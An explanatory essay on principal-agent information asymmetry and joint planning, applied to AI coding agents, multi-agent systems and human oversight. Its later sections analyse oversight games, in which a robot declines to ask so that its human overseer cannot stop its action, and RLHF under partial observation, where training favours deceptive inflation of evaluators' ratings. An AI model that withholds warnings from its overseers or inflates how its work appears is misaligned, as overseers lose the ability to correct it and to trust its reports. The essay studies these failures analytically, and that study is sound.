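# Information asymmetry between principals and agents, and joint planning as a remedy

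## Principals, agents and the case for planning together

A principal sets a task and answers for its result, and an agent carries out the task for the principal. Economists call this relationship agency. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, counted it among "the oldest and commonest codified modes of social interaction" and gave as examples an employer and an employee, and the state and the people it governs. Software can now fill either role. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe arrangements in which one AI system (an orchestrator) divides a task, assigns the parts to other AI systems (subagents) and combines their outputs.

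A principal and an agent rarely know the same things about a task. Information asymmetry exists when at least one of them knows something relevant that the other does not. One proposed remedy is joint planning, a two-way exchange before and during the work in which both parties shape the plan and revise their understanding of the task. Whether this remedy works depends on several separate conditions, and it is easy to assume one of them by accident while arguing for another.

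### What each side knows

A car owner takes a badly running car to a mechanic, who says that several parts need replacing. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) uses this as a standard example of agency, with a mechanic who pads the bill. Suppose instead that the mechanic is honest and wants to help the owner. He knows from inspecting the car that the clutch is nearly worn out, and she knows that she will sell the car for scrap in three weeks. Neither thinks to tell the other, so he fits a new clutch properly but wastes her money.

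The same thing can happen with software. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct AI coding agents, programs that take a task in plain language, then read code, run commands and change files on their own. One of the 19 was a product manager who was turning a scheduling application into a contact manager. The rest of this example is invented. The manager knows that the company wants the change in order to keep one large customer, that the old calendar must keep working until that customer's contract ends, and that the lawyers will not allow the company to store birthdays. Ten minutes in, the agent has read files the manager has never opened and found that the application stores each meeting's guests as a line of free text, so the data cannot show whether two entries refer to the same person. The manager did not mention the restriction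 on birthdays in the typed request, and the agent may well omit the problem with the guest lists from its closing summary.

What the owner and the manager hold is strategic context: what the task is for, how its aims rank, and which limits come from outside it. The mechanic and the coding agent hold execution detail, the things a party learns by doing the work, such as the state of the materials, the obstacles, and the likely effects of each step. (Saying that a program "knows" something is loose talk. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, use "understands" of an AI agent only for the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, and "knows" can bear the same reading.)

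Each party also has a task model, which is its own picture of the goal, the situation, the possible actions and their effects. The idea comes from research on human teams. According to Lindley and colleagues, psychologists proposed that people coordinate better when they hold compatible pictures of the goals, procedures, equipment, constraints and likely actions. Team members with compatible pictures can know different things, and even disagree, provided they understand the differences well enough to work around them. The car owner needs to hear that her clutch is failing and what a new one costs, and he needs to hear about the scrapyard, but she doesn't need to learn how a clutch works. Joint planning has to make the parties' task models compatible, which requires much less than sharing everything they know.

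Both examples are cases of hierarchical control, in which a higher level sets goals and limits and a lower level chooses the actions. Thomas Sheridan's account of human supervisory control, which grew out of aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, divides the higher level's job into five stages. As Park and colleagues summarise it, the supervisor plans (works out goals, constraints and strategy), teaches (turns the plan into instructions for the machine), monitors, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the episode. With coding agents, the first two stages merged. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching," because developers wrote the plan in ordinary language, in enough detail for the agent to act on.

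That merger removes a chance to notice what a plan leaves out. People had that chance when they had to translate the plan into machine commands, and the software they now hand it to may not catch the omissions either. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts coding agents with compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, because coding agents infer intent that the instructions leave underspecified. Where a missing instruction might once have produced an error message, the agent now guesses, and the result may look like finished work.

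Oversight is the principal's ability to judge, correct or stop what the agent does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who direct coding agents and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the output. Oversight therefore begins before the work does, though people tend to picture it as inspection afterward. On their account, one purpose of joint planning is to make the later forms easier. All four forms need a standard to judge by and facts to apply it to. In the contact-manager example, the manager mostly has the standard, while the agent mostly has the facts.

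### Hidden information, hidden action and conflict of interest

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided agency problems into two types. In one, hidden action, the agent does something the principal cannot observe, most typically choosing how much effort to make, and the outcome depends only partly on that action. If the outcome depended on the action alone, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. A patient who recovers cannot tell whether the physician was diligent, because patients of careless physicians sometimes recover too.

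Under hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, and acts on it. Here the principal may see the action perfectly well and still have no idea whether it was the right one. Arrow's leading case is the central planning office of a socialist economy, which can see what a factory produces but does not know what it could have produced. (Much of the literature borrows the insurance terms "moral hazard" for hidden action and "adverse selection" for hidden information. Arrow thought that they really fit only special cases.)

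The mechanic example includes both hidden action, since the owner can't tell whether he tightened every bolt, and hidden information, since the owner could watch the whole job and still not know whether the clutch needed replacing. A coding agent usually leaves a log of its commands, so its actions are hidden only when nobody reads the log. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. But a manager who did read the log, and saw the command that merges two contacts, might still not know whether merging them was sound.

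Joint planning is mainly a remedy for hidden information. Talking before the work starts can help the principal and agent learn what the other knows or what a repository contains, but it cannot reveal what the agent will do once the work begins. Joint planning therefore addresses hidden action only indirectly, by giving the principal a plan to compare the work against.

Both of Arrow's types also cover only the agent's private knowledge and leave out the principal's, which is half of the present subject. Ross had noted in passing that either party may have better information about the state of the world. Strategic context is hidden information that the principal holds. The mechanic could not see that the car's owner planned to scrap it, just as the owner could not see the clutch.

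Conflict of interest is a different matter from either kind of hiddenness. It means that the two parties want different outcomes. The philosopher Travis LaCroix has done the most to pull the two apart. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sets out three axes along which an AI system can fail the people it works for:

- Objectives: how well the goal that the system formally pursues captures what the principal really wants. His example is predictive policing, where the purpose is to reduce crime but the system learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime.
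- Information: how far the principal can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- Principals: whose wants count in the first place, given that developers, users, regulators and the people whom a system affects often want different things.

He calls the axes orthogonal because progress along one does not guarantee progress along the others. They can still affect each other in practice, since biased data can distort the objective, and the people harmed by this are often the least able to correct it. Joint planning addresses the information axis. It can also help with objectives, to the extent that the agent does not know the principal's real goal. It does little about the choice of principals, because only invited parties take part in the planning.

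LaCroix also argues that in the economic setting conflicting aims are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an agency problem. Two small examples show why.

Information asymmetry can cause losses even when the principal's and agent's interests coincide completely. A guessing game from LaCroix's 2022 paper, with numbers added here, shows how. The principal picks a whole number from one to ten, and if the agent guesses it, each receives $10. If they can't communicate, the agent guesses right one time in ten, so each can expect $1. If the principal can say the number, each gets $10. The $9 difference comes from the agent's lack of information, not from greed, laziness or deceit.

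A conflict of interest is not sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Suppose the car's owner can see everything that the mechanic who pads bills sees and does. She offers him a fair price to replace the worn clutch and do nothing else, and no payment if he does anything different. If the price is better than what he could earn from other work that day, he accepts and does exactly what she would have done herself, even though he would still like to sell her a gearbox. Ross made the same point in 1973: if the fee can depend directly on the agent's act, the principal can always choose a fee that forces the act she wants, and the theory loses most of its interest. The example assumes that a court could check whether the mechanic kept to the terms. LaCroix counts non-verifiability, where both parties know the facts but no outsider can confirm them, as a third kind of information problem. He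 also concedes that the result is a theorem about an idealised model and may not carry over to real dealings.

LaCroix also does not extend the whole slogan to AI. An objective function, the formal target that a machine-learning system optimises, is never a complete and correct statement of what people want, so he allows that misaligned objectives can generate the problem in AI cases. This looks like a change from his position in 2022, when he held that agency problems are fundamentally problems of information and that misaligned values only make them worse. The later position seems better. The owner's contract works because the mechanic wants money and she decides when he gets it. An AI system may have no separate want that a contract could use as an incentive, and the faulty target itself drives the behaviour.

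Rauba and colleagues dispute the other half of the slogan. They write that information asymmetry is not a problem in isolation, because agents whose incentives are fully aligned with the principal's report truthfully. But honest parties can still need joint planning. The honest mechanic and the car owner told each other nothing false, yet her money was wasted because neither thought to mention the fact that mattered. Shared aims remove the motive to mislead, but either party may not know what the other is missing, and in the guessing game the parties still have no way to speak. Ross's results support this. He showed that a fee which gives both parties the same attitude to risk leads the agent to choose the act the principal prefers, but he assumed that both hold the same beliefs about the world. He worried that this assumption might exclude something essential, since better information is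 often the reason for having an agent.

### The five claims

The argument for joint planning needs five claims, each of which could turn out false while the others stand.

1. The knowledge split persists. Principals go on knowing things about the purpose of a task that agents do not, and agents go on knowing things about the work that principals do not, even with experience and better tools (with AI systems, one reason is that each can take in only a limited amount of text at a time). An arrangement in which one party could cheaply hold everything relevant that the other holds, and keep it up to date, would refute this.

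2. The split harms oversight even when aims agree. It would be false if principals whose agents share their aims could judge, correct and stop the work just as well without the agents' execution detail as with it.

3. Exchange can carry the missing knowledge. Each party can put what the other lacks into a form that the other can use, at a cost worth paying. Against this would count a finding that pairs who plan together end up with task models no closer, on the points that matter, than pairs in which the principal simply writes an instruction.

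4. Both parties report truthfully. Arrow's factories are the standing worry, since a factory that reveals its full capacity can expect a harder target next year. The claim fails wherever a principal or an agent gains by shading what it reports during planning, and does so.

5. The shared picture survives execution. Refuting it would take work that regularly moves away from the plan, because the facts change or because the agent does something else, while the principal goes on judging by the plan.

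Joint planning is needed only if the knowledge gap between principal and agent does harm and won't close by itself. Even then, it will not be enough if the exchange of knowledge fails, a party lies, or the work departs from the plan. These are all matters of degree, and sharing even half of the missing knowledge may still be well worthwhile.

The claim about truthful reporting is the easiest to assume without noticing. Many formal models, including the guessing game, assume a common payoff, meaning that both parties receive the same score for an outcome, so neither gains by misleading the other. This is a sensible way to isolate the harm caused by ignorance alone. But it also removes the main motive for lying, so these models' results are not evidence that real principals and agents tell each other the truth.

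## Why knowledge divides between the two levels

Even when a principal and an agent want the same result, they don't tell each other everything at the start. There are several reasons for this, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Some of what the agent knows is too local or short-lived to pass on, and some of it the principal has no time to hear. Designers sometimes hide information deliberately. With AI agents, nobody can yet read part of what drives their behaviour.

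### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against centrally planning whole economies. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His objection concerned knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle, whose skills are going to waste, or which surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full.

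Such knowledge is hard to send upward, partly because a central board works from statistics. Whoever compiles statistics has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Suppose the coding agent in the contact-manager example accurately reported that the application holds 40,000 meetings with their guests. The product manager would still not learn that the guest lists are free text. Knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that even a highly mechanised plant needs new adjustments every day to keep running. If a board gathered all the facts before issuing orders, some of those facts would no longer be true. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions.

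The point about statistics holds up less well today than the point about change. An agent can now report a paragraph instead of a number, and software can process thousands of paragraphs. But a paragraph also goes out of date, and the agent has to choose what to include before anyone knows which details will matter.

Hayek thought that the man on the spot needs more than local knowledge, because he also has to fit his decisions into a wider pattern that he can't see. In a market, he learns what he needs to know from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users see the price rise and use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A delegated task usually has no such signal. When the lawyers forbid the company to store birthdays, the coding agent doesn't see any number rise, so the manager has to tell it about the rule. Moving decisions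 down to the agent therefore also creates its need for strategic context.

### Scarce attention

A manager may have good reason not to learn the details even when she could. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which knowledge means the ability to solve problems, and derives the hierarchy from the resources needed to learn and to ask.

The model starts with workers who run into problems as they produce, some of common kinds and others of rare kinds. Knowing how to solve a common kind is useful more often, so workers learn the common kinds first and stop when the next kind would come up too seldom to justify the cost of learning it. A worker can take a problem he can't solve to somebody else, but that person has to spend time listening, whether or not she knows the answer. He also can't tell from the problem who would know. (If he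 could, he would go straight to the right specialist, and the firm would have little use for a hierarchy.) The firm therefore does best to send unsolved problems to people who do no production work and specialise in the rarer kinds.

An invented example shows why this saves money. Each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80 percent of them, and hearing a question takes a tenth of a manager's day. Each worker's questions then take up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of her day, so she can serve 50 workers. In general, if the workers can solve a share *q* of their problems and a question takes a share *h* of a day, one manager can serve 1/(*h*(1 − *q*)) of them. A kind of problem that each worker meets once in a hundred days reaches a manager of 50 workers every other day. The firm pays for one course if it teaches her to solve it, and for 50 if it teaches all the workers. She has no reason to learn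 the common problems, since the workers solve those themselves. If there are problems she can't solve either, they go to a smaller group above her, and the firm takes the shape of a pyramid.

Faster communication may move the boundary between what the workers know and what the manager knows, but it does not remove it. If hearing a question took half as long, the same manager could serve 100 workers, and the firm might then save money by teaching the workers less and letting them ask more.

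Garicano's model only partly fits delegated tasks. The manager in his model is better at solving problems than her workers, but she has no private information comparable to the car owner's plan to scrap her car. The model therefore explains why knowledge of routine details stays at the lower level, but not why knowledge of the work's purpose stays at the upper level.

Passing up only the exceptions saves attention, but it also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. The honest mechanic sent no question up because he considered a worn clutch routine. AI agents have the same weakness. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, let a small, fast model consult a larger one. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that the small model was not good enough at knowing when to ask or what to ask about, though the arrangement worked well between two strong models.

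### Hiding information on purpose

Engineers have also created this division deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which takes a very long time on large problems. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton tried to speed this up with a hierarchy of managers inside one program. They tested it on a 32-by-32 maze with a hidden goal. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, the four managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current area.

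Two rules govern what passes between the levels. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails to carry out its order gets no reward, even if what it did happens to achieve the manager's goal. Under information hiding, a sub-manager does not know what task its manager was given, and the level above the manager does not know how the manager carried out that task. But a manager does need to know when its order has been fulfilled and roughly how much effort that took.

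The purpose was to make each manager's problem small. The manager of one quarter of the maze has 256 squares under it, but it chooses its orders by looking only at which of four sub-areas the program is in. The feudal system started more slowly than an ordinary learner, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, and later learned much faster to reach the goal. (Dayan and Hinton had hardly tuned either system and advised care in reading the results.)

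They acknowledged that a sub-manager that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face the whole maze, and the hierarchy would have no point. They worried more that a manager's coarse view might leave out details that the future depended on, which could make the problem insoluble for the manager.

Neural-network versions followed in the 2010s, with a manager that sets goals at a slow pace and a worker that acts at every step. *Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extended the idea to one manager and several workers acting at once. The manager pursued the environment's reward, while the workers were rewarded for reaching the manager's subgoals, so the design kept much of reward hiding.

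Systems built from language models don't need such rules, because an orchestrator writes its orders in ordinary language and can include the reasons for them. But a subagent usually starts with only what the orchestrator writes, so anything the orchestrator leaves out stays hidden by default.

### What is peculiar to AI agents

Rauba and colleagues identify three sources of private information in systems of AI agents.

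- Finite context windows. A context window is the amount of text that a language model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Whatever a subagent has read in its own window remains private until the subagent passes it on.
- Opaque policies. Training fixes the numerical weights that determine how a model behaves. An engineer can print them out, but working out what computation they perform is very hard.
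- Partly hidden reasoning. Many models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the principal usually sees only an explanation composed afterwards. Where the reasoning is visible it may not match what really produced the answer, and some newer methods move it out of words altogether, into the model's internal states.

They count all of this as information that the agent has and the principal lacks. That seems right for what a subagent has read but wrong for its weights. A subagent can describe a file it has opened, but it can no more report its own weights than the mechanic can report the state of his neurons, so joint planning can't give the principal that information. Hidden reasoning is in between, since a developer can often display it but can't be sure that it is accurate.

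Human principals and orchestrators face different limits on how much they can see. A person has limited time, and delegation saves no time once checking the work takes longer than doing it. An orchestrator can run for longer, but its context window is limited. If ten subagents each fill a window as large as the orchestrator's, it can't hold everything they have read at once. It could work through the material in pieces, though Rauba and colleagues point out that models tend to lose information in long inputs.

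Subagents send up very little of what they read. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of advice from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns 1,000 to 2,000. A subagent that used 30,000 tokens and returned 1,500 would keep back 95 percent.

### The dispute over separate contexts

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice, a day apart, on whether to divide knowledge in this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans a piece of research and sends several subagents to search at once, each with its own context window. Anthropic regards the separation as a benefit because the subagents can follow different leads without distracting one another, and each condenses a large amount of material before the orchestrator sees it. An orchestrator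 with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test of research tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from dividing the knowledge. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company also found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores on a public test of web research. Some of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens, although separate context windows also let the system use more tokens than one window can hold.

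Anthropic reported that early versions of its orchestrator gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The orchestrator could not redirect subagents once they had started, and the subagents could not coordinate among themselves. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context, including most coding.

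Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, imagines an orchestrator that splits the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. The one assigned the background misreads its instructions and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the whole task would only partly help, because the orchestrator has already talked with the user and inspected files, and any of those details could change what the task means. Yan therefore recommends passing on the full record of what earlier agents did. Even then, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may still clash. Because "actions carry implicit decisions," his default was a single agent working in one continuous context.

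The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Anthropic's evidence comes from reading tasks, where two subagents that misunderstand each other waste effort but don't break each other's work. Yan was concerned with writing tasks. He noted with approval that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents at the time mainly to answer questions and never ran them in parallel with the main agent.

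Both have since changed their positions, partly toward each other's. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, warns against the fashion for multi-agent designs. In a passage that panicdev (2026) quotes in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, Anthropic says that teams had spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

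Yan now accepts a narrower class of multi-agent systems, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. An agent that reviews Devin's code catches an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coder beforehand. Yan gives two explanations. A reviewer that has not seen the instructions has to reason backward from the code, and may question something that the coder accepted because the user asked for it. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, so a reviewer that skips hours of history has more capacity left for the code. But the coder still has to judge the reviewer's findings against what the user wanted, which the reviewer does not know.

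That finding seems to conflict with the advice to share as much context as possible. It suggests that a party whose job is to check can benefit from some ignorance that would harm one whose job is to build. However, Cognition has published no controlled comparison, and both companies are describing products they sell. There is some outside evidence that separate agents struggle to maintain a shared understanding. O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering* cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of more than 1,600 annotated records of multi-agent runs, and attributes 36 percent of the failures to misalignment between agents. Misalignment here means that the agents lacked a shared understanding of what had happened and what they had decided, not that their aims conflicted.

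### Where the tidy picture fails

So far the principal has known the purpose and the agent the details. Real cases are often messier.

Sometimes the principal knows the details better, and delegation can lose some of them. In 2024 many coding tools had a large model decide on a change and describe it in words, and a small model rewrite the file. The large model had already settled on the change, but the small one often misread the description because of slight ambiguities. Yan reports that by 2025 a single model more often made the decision and the edit in one step. A senior programmer who wrote most of an application is in a similar position to the large model when she hands a repair to a coding agent, but her knowledge goes out of date. If a colleague changed the database last month, the agent that opens the file today has information that she doesn't.

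The agent may also find evidence that the goal is mistaken. Suppose the agent building the contact manager finds, in a neglected file, that the large customer already copies all its contacts into another company's system every night. The customer may not need a contact manager. But the agent doesn't know that the project exists to keep this customer, so it treats the discovery as a minor fact about data exports. The manager would see at once what it meant, but will never open that file. Neither can tell that the goal is mistaken until they put the two facts together. A feudal sub-manager would have earned its full reward for building the contact manager anyway. Present systems don't handle this reliably either, and Yan lists as an open problem how a subagent can pass on a discovery that should change what the other subagents are doing.

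A principal may also have complete logs but no time to read them. Suppose a manager runs ten coding agents, and each agent's daily log takes 40 minutes to read carefully. Reading them all would take six hours and 40 minutes, so she may know almost nothing about what the agents did that day, even though she has access to all of it. Cognition (2026) has proposed that coding tools record traces of their agents' work to make software development "legible," which would help her look something up once she suspects a problem. She could also have another AI system summarise the logs, but that system would be another agent with information she lacked, because she would not know what it had left out.

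### Longer contexts and fuller logs

Longer context windows can remove the split between an orchestrator and its subagents when the whole task fits comfortably into one window, because a single agent can then do all of it. Anthropic's recent advice to use fewer subagents is consistent with this. Larger tasks still won't fit, and if Yan is right that models reason worse over long contexts, filling a bigger window will not always be worthwhile, though better training may reduce that problem. Rauba and colleagues argue more generally that there would be little reason to delegate if watching everything required no resources.

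Even if the subagents are merged into one agent, a person still directs it. A longer context helps the agent learn what the person knows, but not the reverse. If a company gave the agent its emails, contracts and meeting notes, the agent might find the ban on storing birthdays by itself, but it would not find what nobody had written down. The manager, for example, may not decide whether keeping the old calendar matters more than delivering on time until she has to choose.

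Full logs help in the other direction, from agent to principal. They let anyone who looks see the agent's hidden actions, including which files it opened, but they don't give the manager more time, and they include her reasons only if she typed them. It therefore seems safe to say that the split in knowledge persists when a person directs an agent on any sizeable task. Between AI systems, the split is partly a design choice, and developers whose task fits into one context window can avoid it by not dividing the task.

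## What the split costs oversight when both want the same result

In the guessing game, both parties lost money only because of ignorance, but the principal had nothing to oversee. Several other models add oversight and still give both parties the same payoff, so a conflict of interest can't explain a bad result.

### Private knowledge on both sides

These models build on a game that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined. In the game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour.

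In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so if she were working alone she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw her do this would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04. If the robot infers from this that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, and she gains 3.2. Because they share the same reward, she has a reason to teach the robot her preferences and it has a reason to learn them.

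Only the human has private information in that game. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), the human privately knows her values, and the AI privately knows how good its proposed action is.

The moves come from Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, where neither side had private knowledge. Both sides see a proposed action. The AI either plays, which carries the action out, or asks. At the same moment the human settles whether she would trust or oversee if it asked. If the AI asks and she trusts, the action goes ahead anyway. If it asks and she oversees, she can change the action or stop it. She can't overrule a play. Overman and Bayati chose that rule to represent settings where forcing the AI to stop is infeasible or too expensive, so that safety depends on its asking. In Tong's game, both parties receive the same payoff,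 less a cost for each ask and each act of oversight. (A related model, the partially observable off-switch game, concerns who should decide whether a machine stays on when each side sees only part of the situation.)

### The warehouse robot

Tong's main example is a warehouse where a floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot arm on wheels. The robot proposes a fast, long-reach grasp for an item on a top shelf. Its cameras and force sensors, which the operator can't read, show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will topple the stack into the aisle.

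The value of the grasp is the average of the values the operator places on the results she could see afterwards, weighted by their probabilities.

| Result | Probability if the rack is hazardous | Probability if it is safe | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples, aisle blocked | 0.70 | 0 | −1000 |
| Item dropped, minor spill | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
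| Pick 30 percent faster, no incident | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| Faster, with minor misalignment | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

The grasp has an expected value of 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430 if the rack is safe and 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 if it is hazardous. The robot knows which column of probabilities applies and the operator knows the values, so neither can calculate the correct expected value alone.

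The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49. Stopping it would be worth 0, so she would trust the robot. She would oversee only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1270, or about 34 percent.

The robot also doesn't know whether the operator minds toppled stacks. Tong allows for another kind of operator, for whom the grasp does no net harm even with a bad bracket (perhaps the aisle is closed and the rack is due for demolition), and makes the two kinds equally likely. Asking costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing. The robot works out that even an operator who minds will trust it, because her estimate is positive. Since asking wouldn't stop the grasp, the robot doesn't ask. If the operator does mind, the team loses 840 on average, although both parties wanted the same thing and each chose sensibly given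 what the other would do.

Suppose both know that the robot asks only when the rack is hazardous. When it asks, the operator knows that the grasp is worth −840 to her, and she stops it. Asking always reduces the robot's payoff by 100, but it avoids a loss of 840 if the operator minds. It is worthwhile once the chance that she minds exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent. At 50 percent, asking gains an average of 420 − 100 = 320 whenever there is a hazard. Hazards occur in 30 percent of rounds, so the protocol gains an average of 96 per round.

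The protocol raises the average result for an operator who minds from 49 to 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 100 = 271, a gain of 222. An operator who doesn't mind loses 30 to pointless requests. The two changes average to the same gain of 96.

Some harm remains even under the best protocol. If only one operator in ten minded a blocked aisle, asking would save 84 on average but cost 100, so the robot should never ask, and the operator who minded would get a blocked aisle. That harm comes from the robot's ignorance of her values, so both halves of the split can cause harm.

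### A request that is not read as evidence

The operator in this story only needs to take the robot's request as a sign that something is wrong, and she can do that without knowing what a shelf bracket is. Tong's "myopic" operator does not make this inference, and decides whether to oversee based on what she believed before the robot asked. Tong suggests that a person might behave this way because the two sides have no commonly known protocol, the request is not credible, or the interface does not present it as a warning.

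Requests can also become uninformative when an agent makes too many. If the robot asked before every grasp, a request would not change the operator's estimate of 30 percent, and she would approve it without checking. A developer who approves dozens of similar permission requests a day may be in the same position.

It is fair to criticize Tong for assuming the myopic rule rather than deriving it. A thoughtful operator could infer that something was wrong whenever the robot asked, because it shares her payoff and asking reduces that payoff. But the bad arrangement is stable even for thoughtful players. As long as she would trust the robot when it asks, it is right not to ask, and as long as it never asks, her readiness to trust doesn't affect her payoff. Neither gains by changing alone, so they have to change together, which is easier if they can talk beforehand.

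The myopic rule can also leave the operator better off with a more dangerous robot. Suppose the chance of a hazard were 40 percent instead of 30. Her estimate of the grasp would fall to 258 − 336 = −78, so she would stop it if asked. The robot would therefore ask whenever the rack was hazardous, and an operator who minds would average 258 − 40 = 218, compared with 49 before. She gains because the higher chance of a hazard makes her willing to act on the robot's requests.

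### Learning over repeated rounds

Tong describes two remedies for when the same proposal comes up repeatedly. One is passive learning, in which the robot keeps acting and the operator revises her belief as she sees the results. In the warehouse, a single hazardous grasp is enough to push her estimate of the hazard past her threshold. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves the rack is unsafe, because neither happens with a safe one. Even if the pick goes normally and the instability shows up later, her estimate rises from 30 to 46 percent, which is past the threshold. But learning this way costs 840 on average.

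Damage can take much longer to notice in software. Tong's other example is a chief executive, again with no technical background, whose coding agent proposes to rewrite the login code. The agent has found a flaw that the rewrite will expose, causing occasional failures under heavy use. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent makes such a change every week. Users see a failure in 20 percent of weeks if its approach is faulty and in 10 percent if it is sound. The executive initially puts the chance that the approach is faulty at 10 percent, and would step in if that estimate rose above 34 percent.

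Tong gives bounds on how long she will take. The bounds use her belief in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a fault divided by the chance of none. Let *L* be the distance from her starting point to her threshold, *η* the average amount one result moves her toward it when the approach is faulty, and *M* the most any one result can move her toward it. The expected number of rounds is between *L*/*η* and (*L* + *M*)/*η*. Here *L* is about 1.53, *η* about 0.044 and *M* about 0.69, so on average she steps in after between 34 and 50 weeks.

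The other solution is for the agent to ask even when it expects the human to trust. In Tong's version, the human ignores the request in the round it arrives but uses it afterwards, so the warehouse operator stops the grasp from the second round on. The first grasp still goes wrong and costs an extra 100. The policy is worthwhile if the chance that the operator minds exceeds 12 percent divided by the discount factor, the weight the parties give to the next round relative to this one. A factor of 0.9 raises the threshold to about 13 percent.

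That result is weaker than it sounds, because the alternative is a robot that plays forever without oversight. Tong leaves open how asking compares with passive learning. Asking gains nothing in the warehouse, since the operator would have learned the same thing from the first bad grasp by the second round. For the executive, an early request could prevent most of a year of faulty changes.

The model has other limits. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the myopic rule on real operators. It assumes that the robot knows the state of the rack for certain, and that nothing physical carries over between rounds, so a toppled stack never blocks the aisle the next day. The 12 and 34 percent thresholds assume that the operator can only accept the grasp or stop it, and that hazards are equally likely with both kinds of operator. They also assume that oversight is free. If it cost 50,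 she would oversee only above 38 percent. The game proves that shared aims are not enough for good oversight, but we can't use it to estimate how often they fall short in practice.

### Training on a partial view

The operator's ignorance spoils single decisions. When people's judgments also train the agent, their ignorance can change what the agent aims at.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a program infers what they value from their choices, and training pushes the model toward outputs the program scores highly. Earlier theory assumed that these evaluators could see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when evaluators see only part of it, such as the log of a software installation, and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. Standard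 training then favours whatever looks best to them.

Evaluators' rating of a piece of work equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. Suppose the best possible work is worth 10 but is rated 8, while another piece is worth 7 but is rated 9. Training then reinforces the second piece. The rating minus the value has gone from −2 to +2, which can happen only if evaluators overestimate more or underestimate less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, where the agent raises its score by making evaluators overrate it more. They call the second overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that evaluators underrate it less. They prove that when training misses the best behaviour in this way, at least one of the two must occur.

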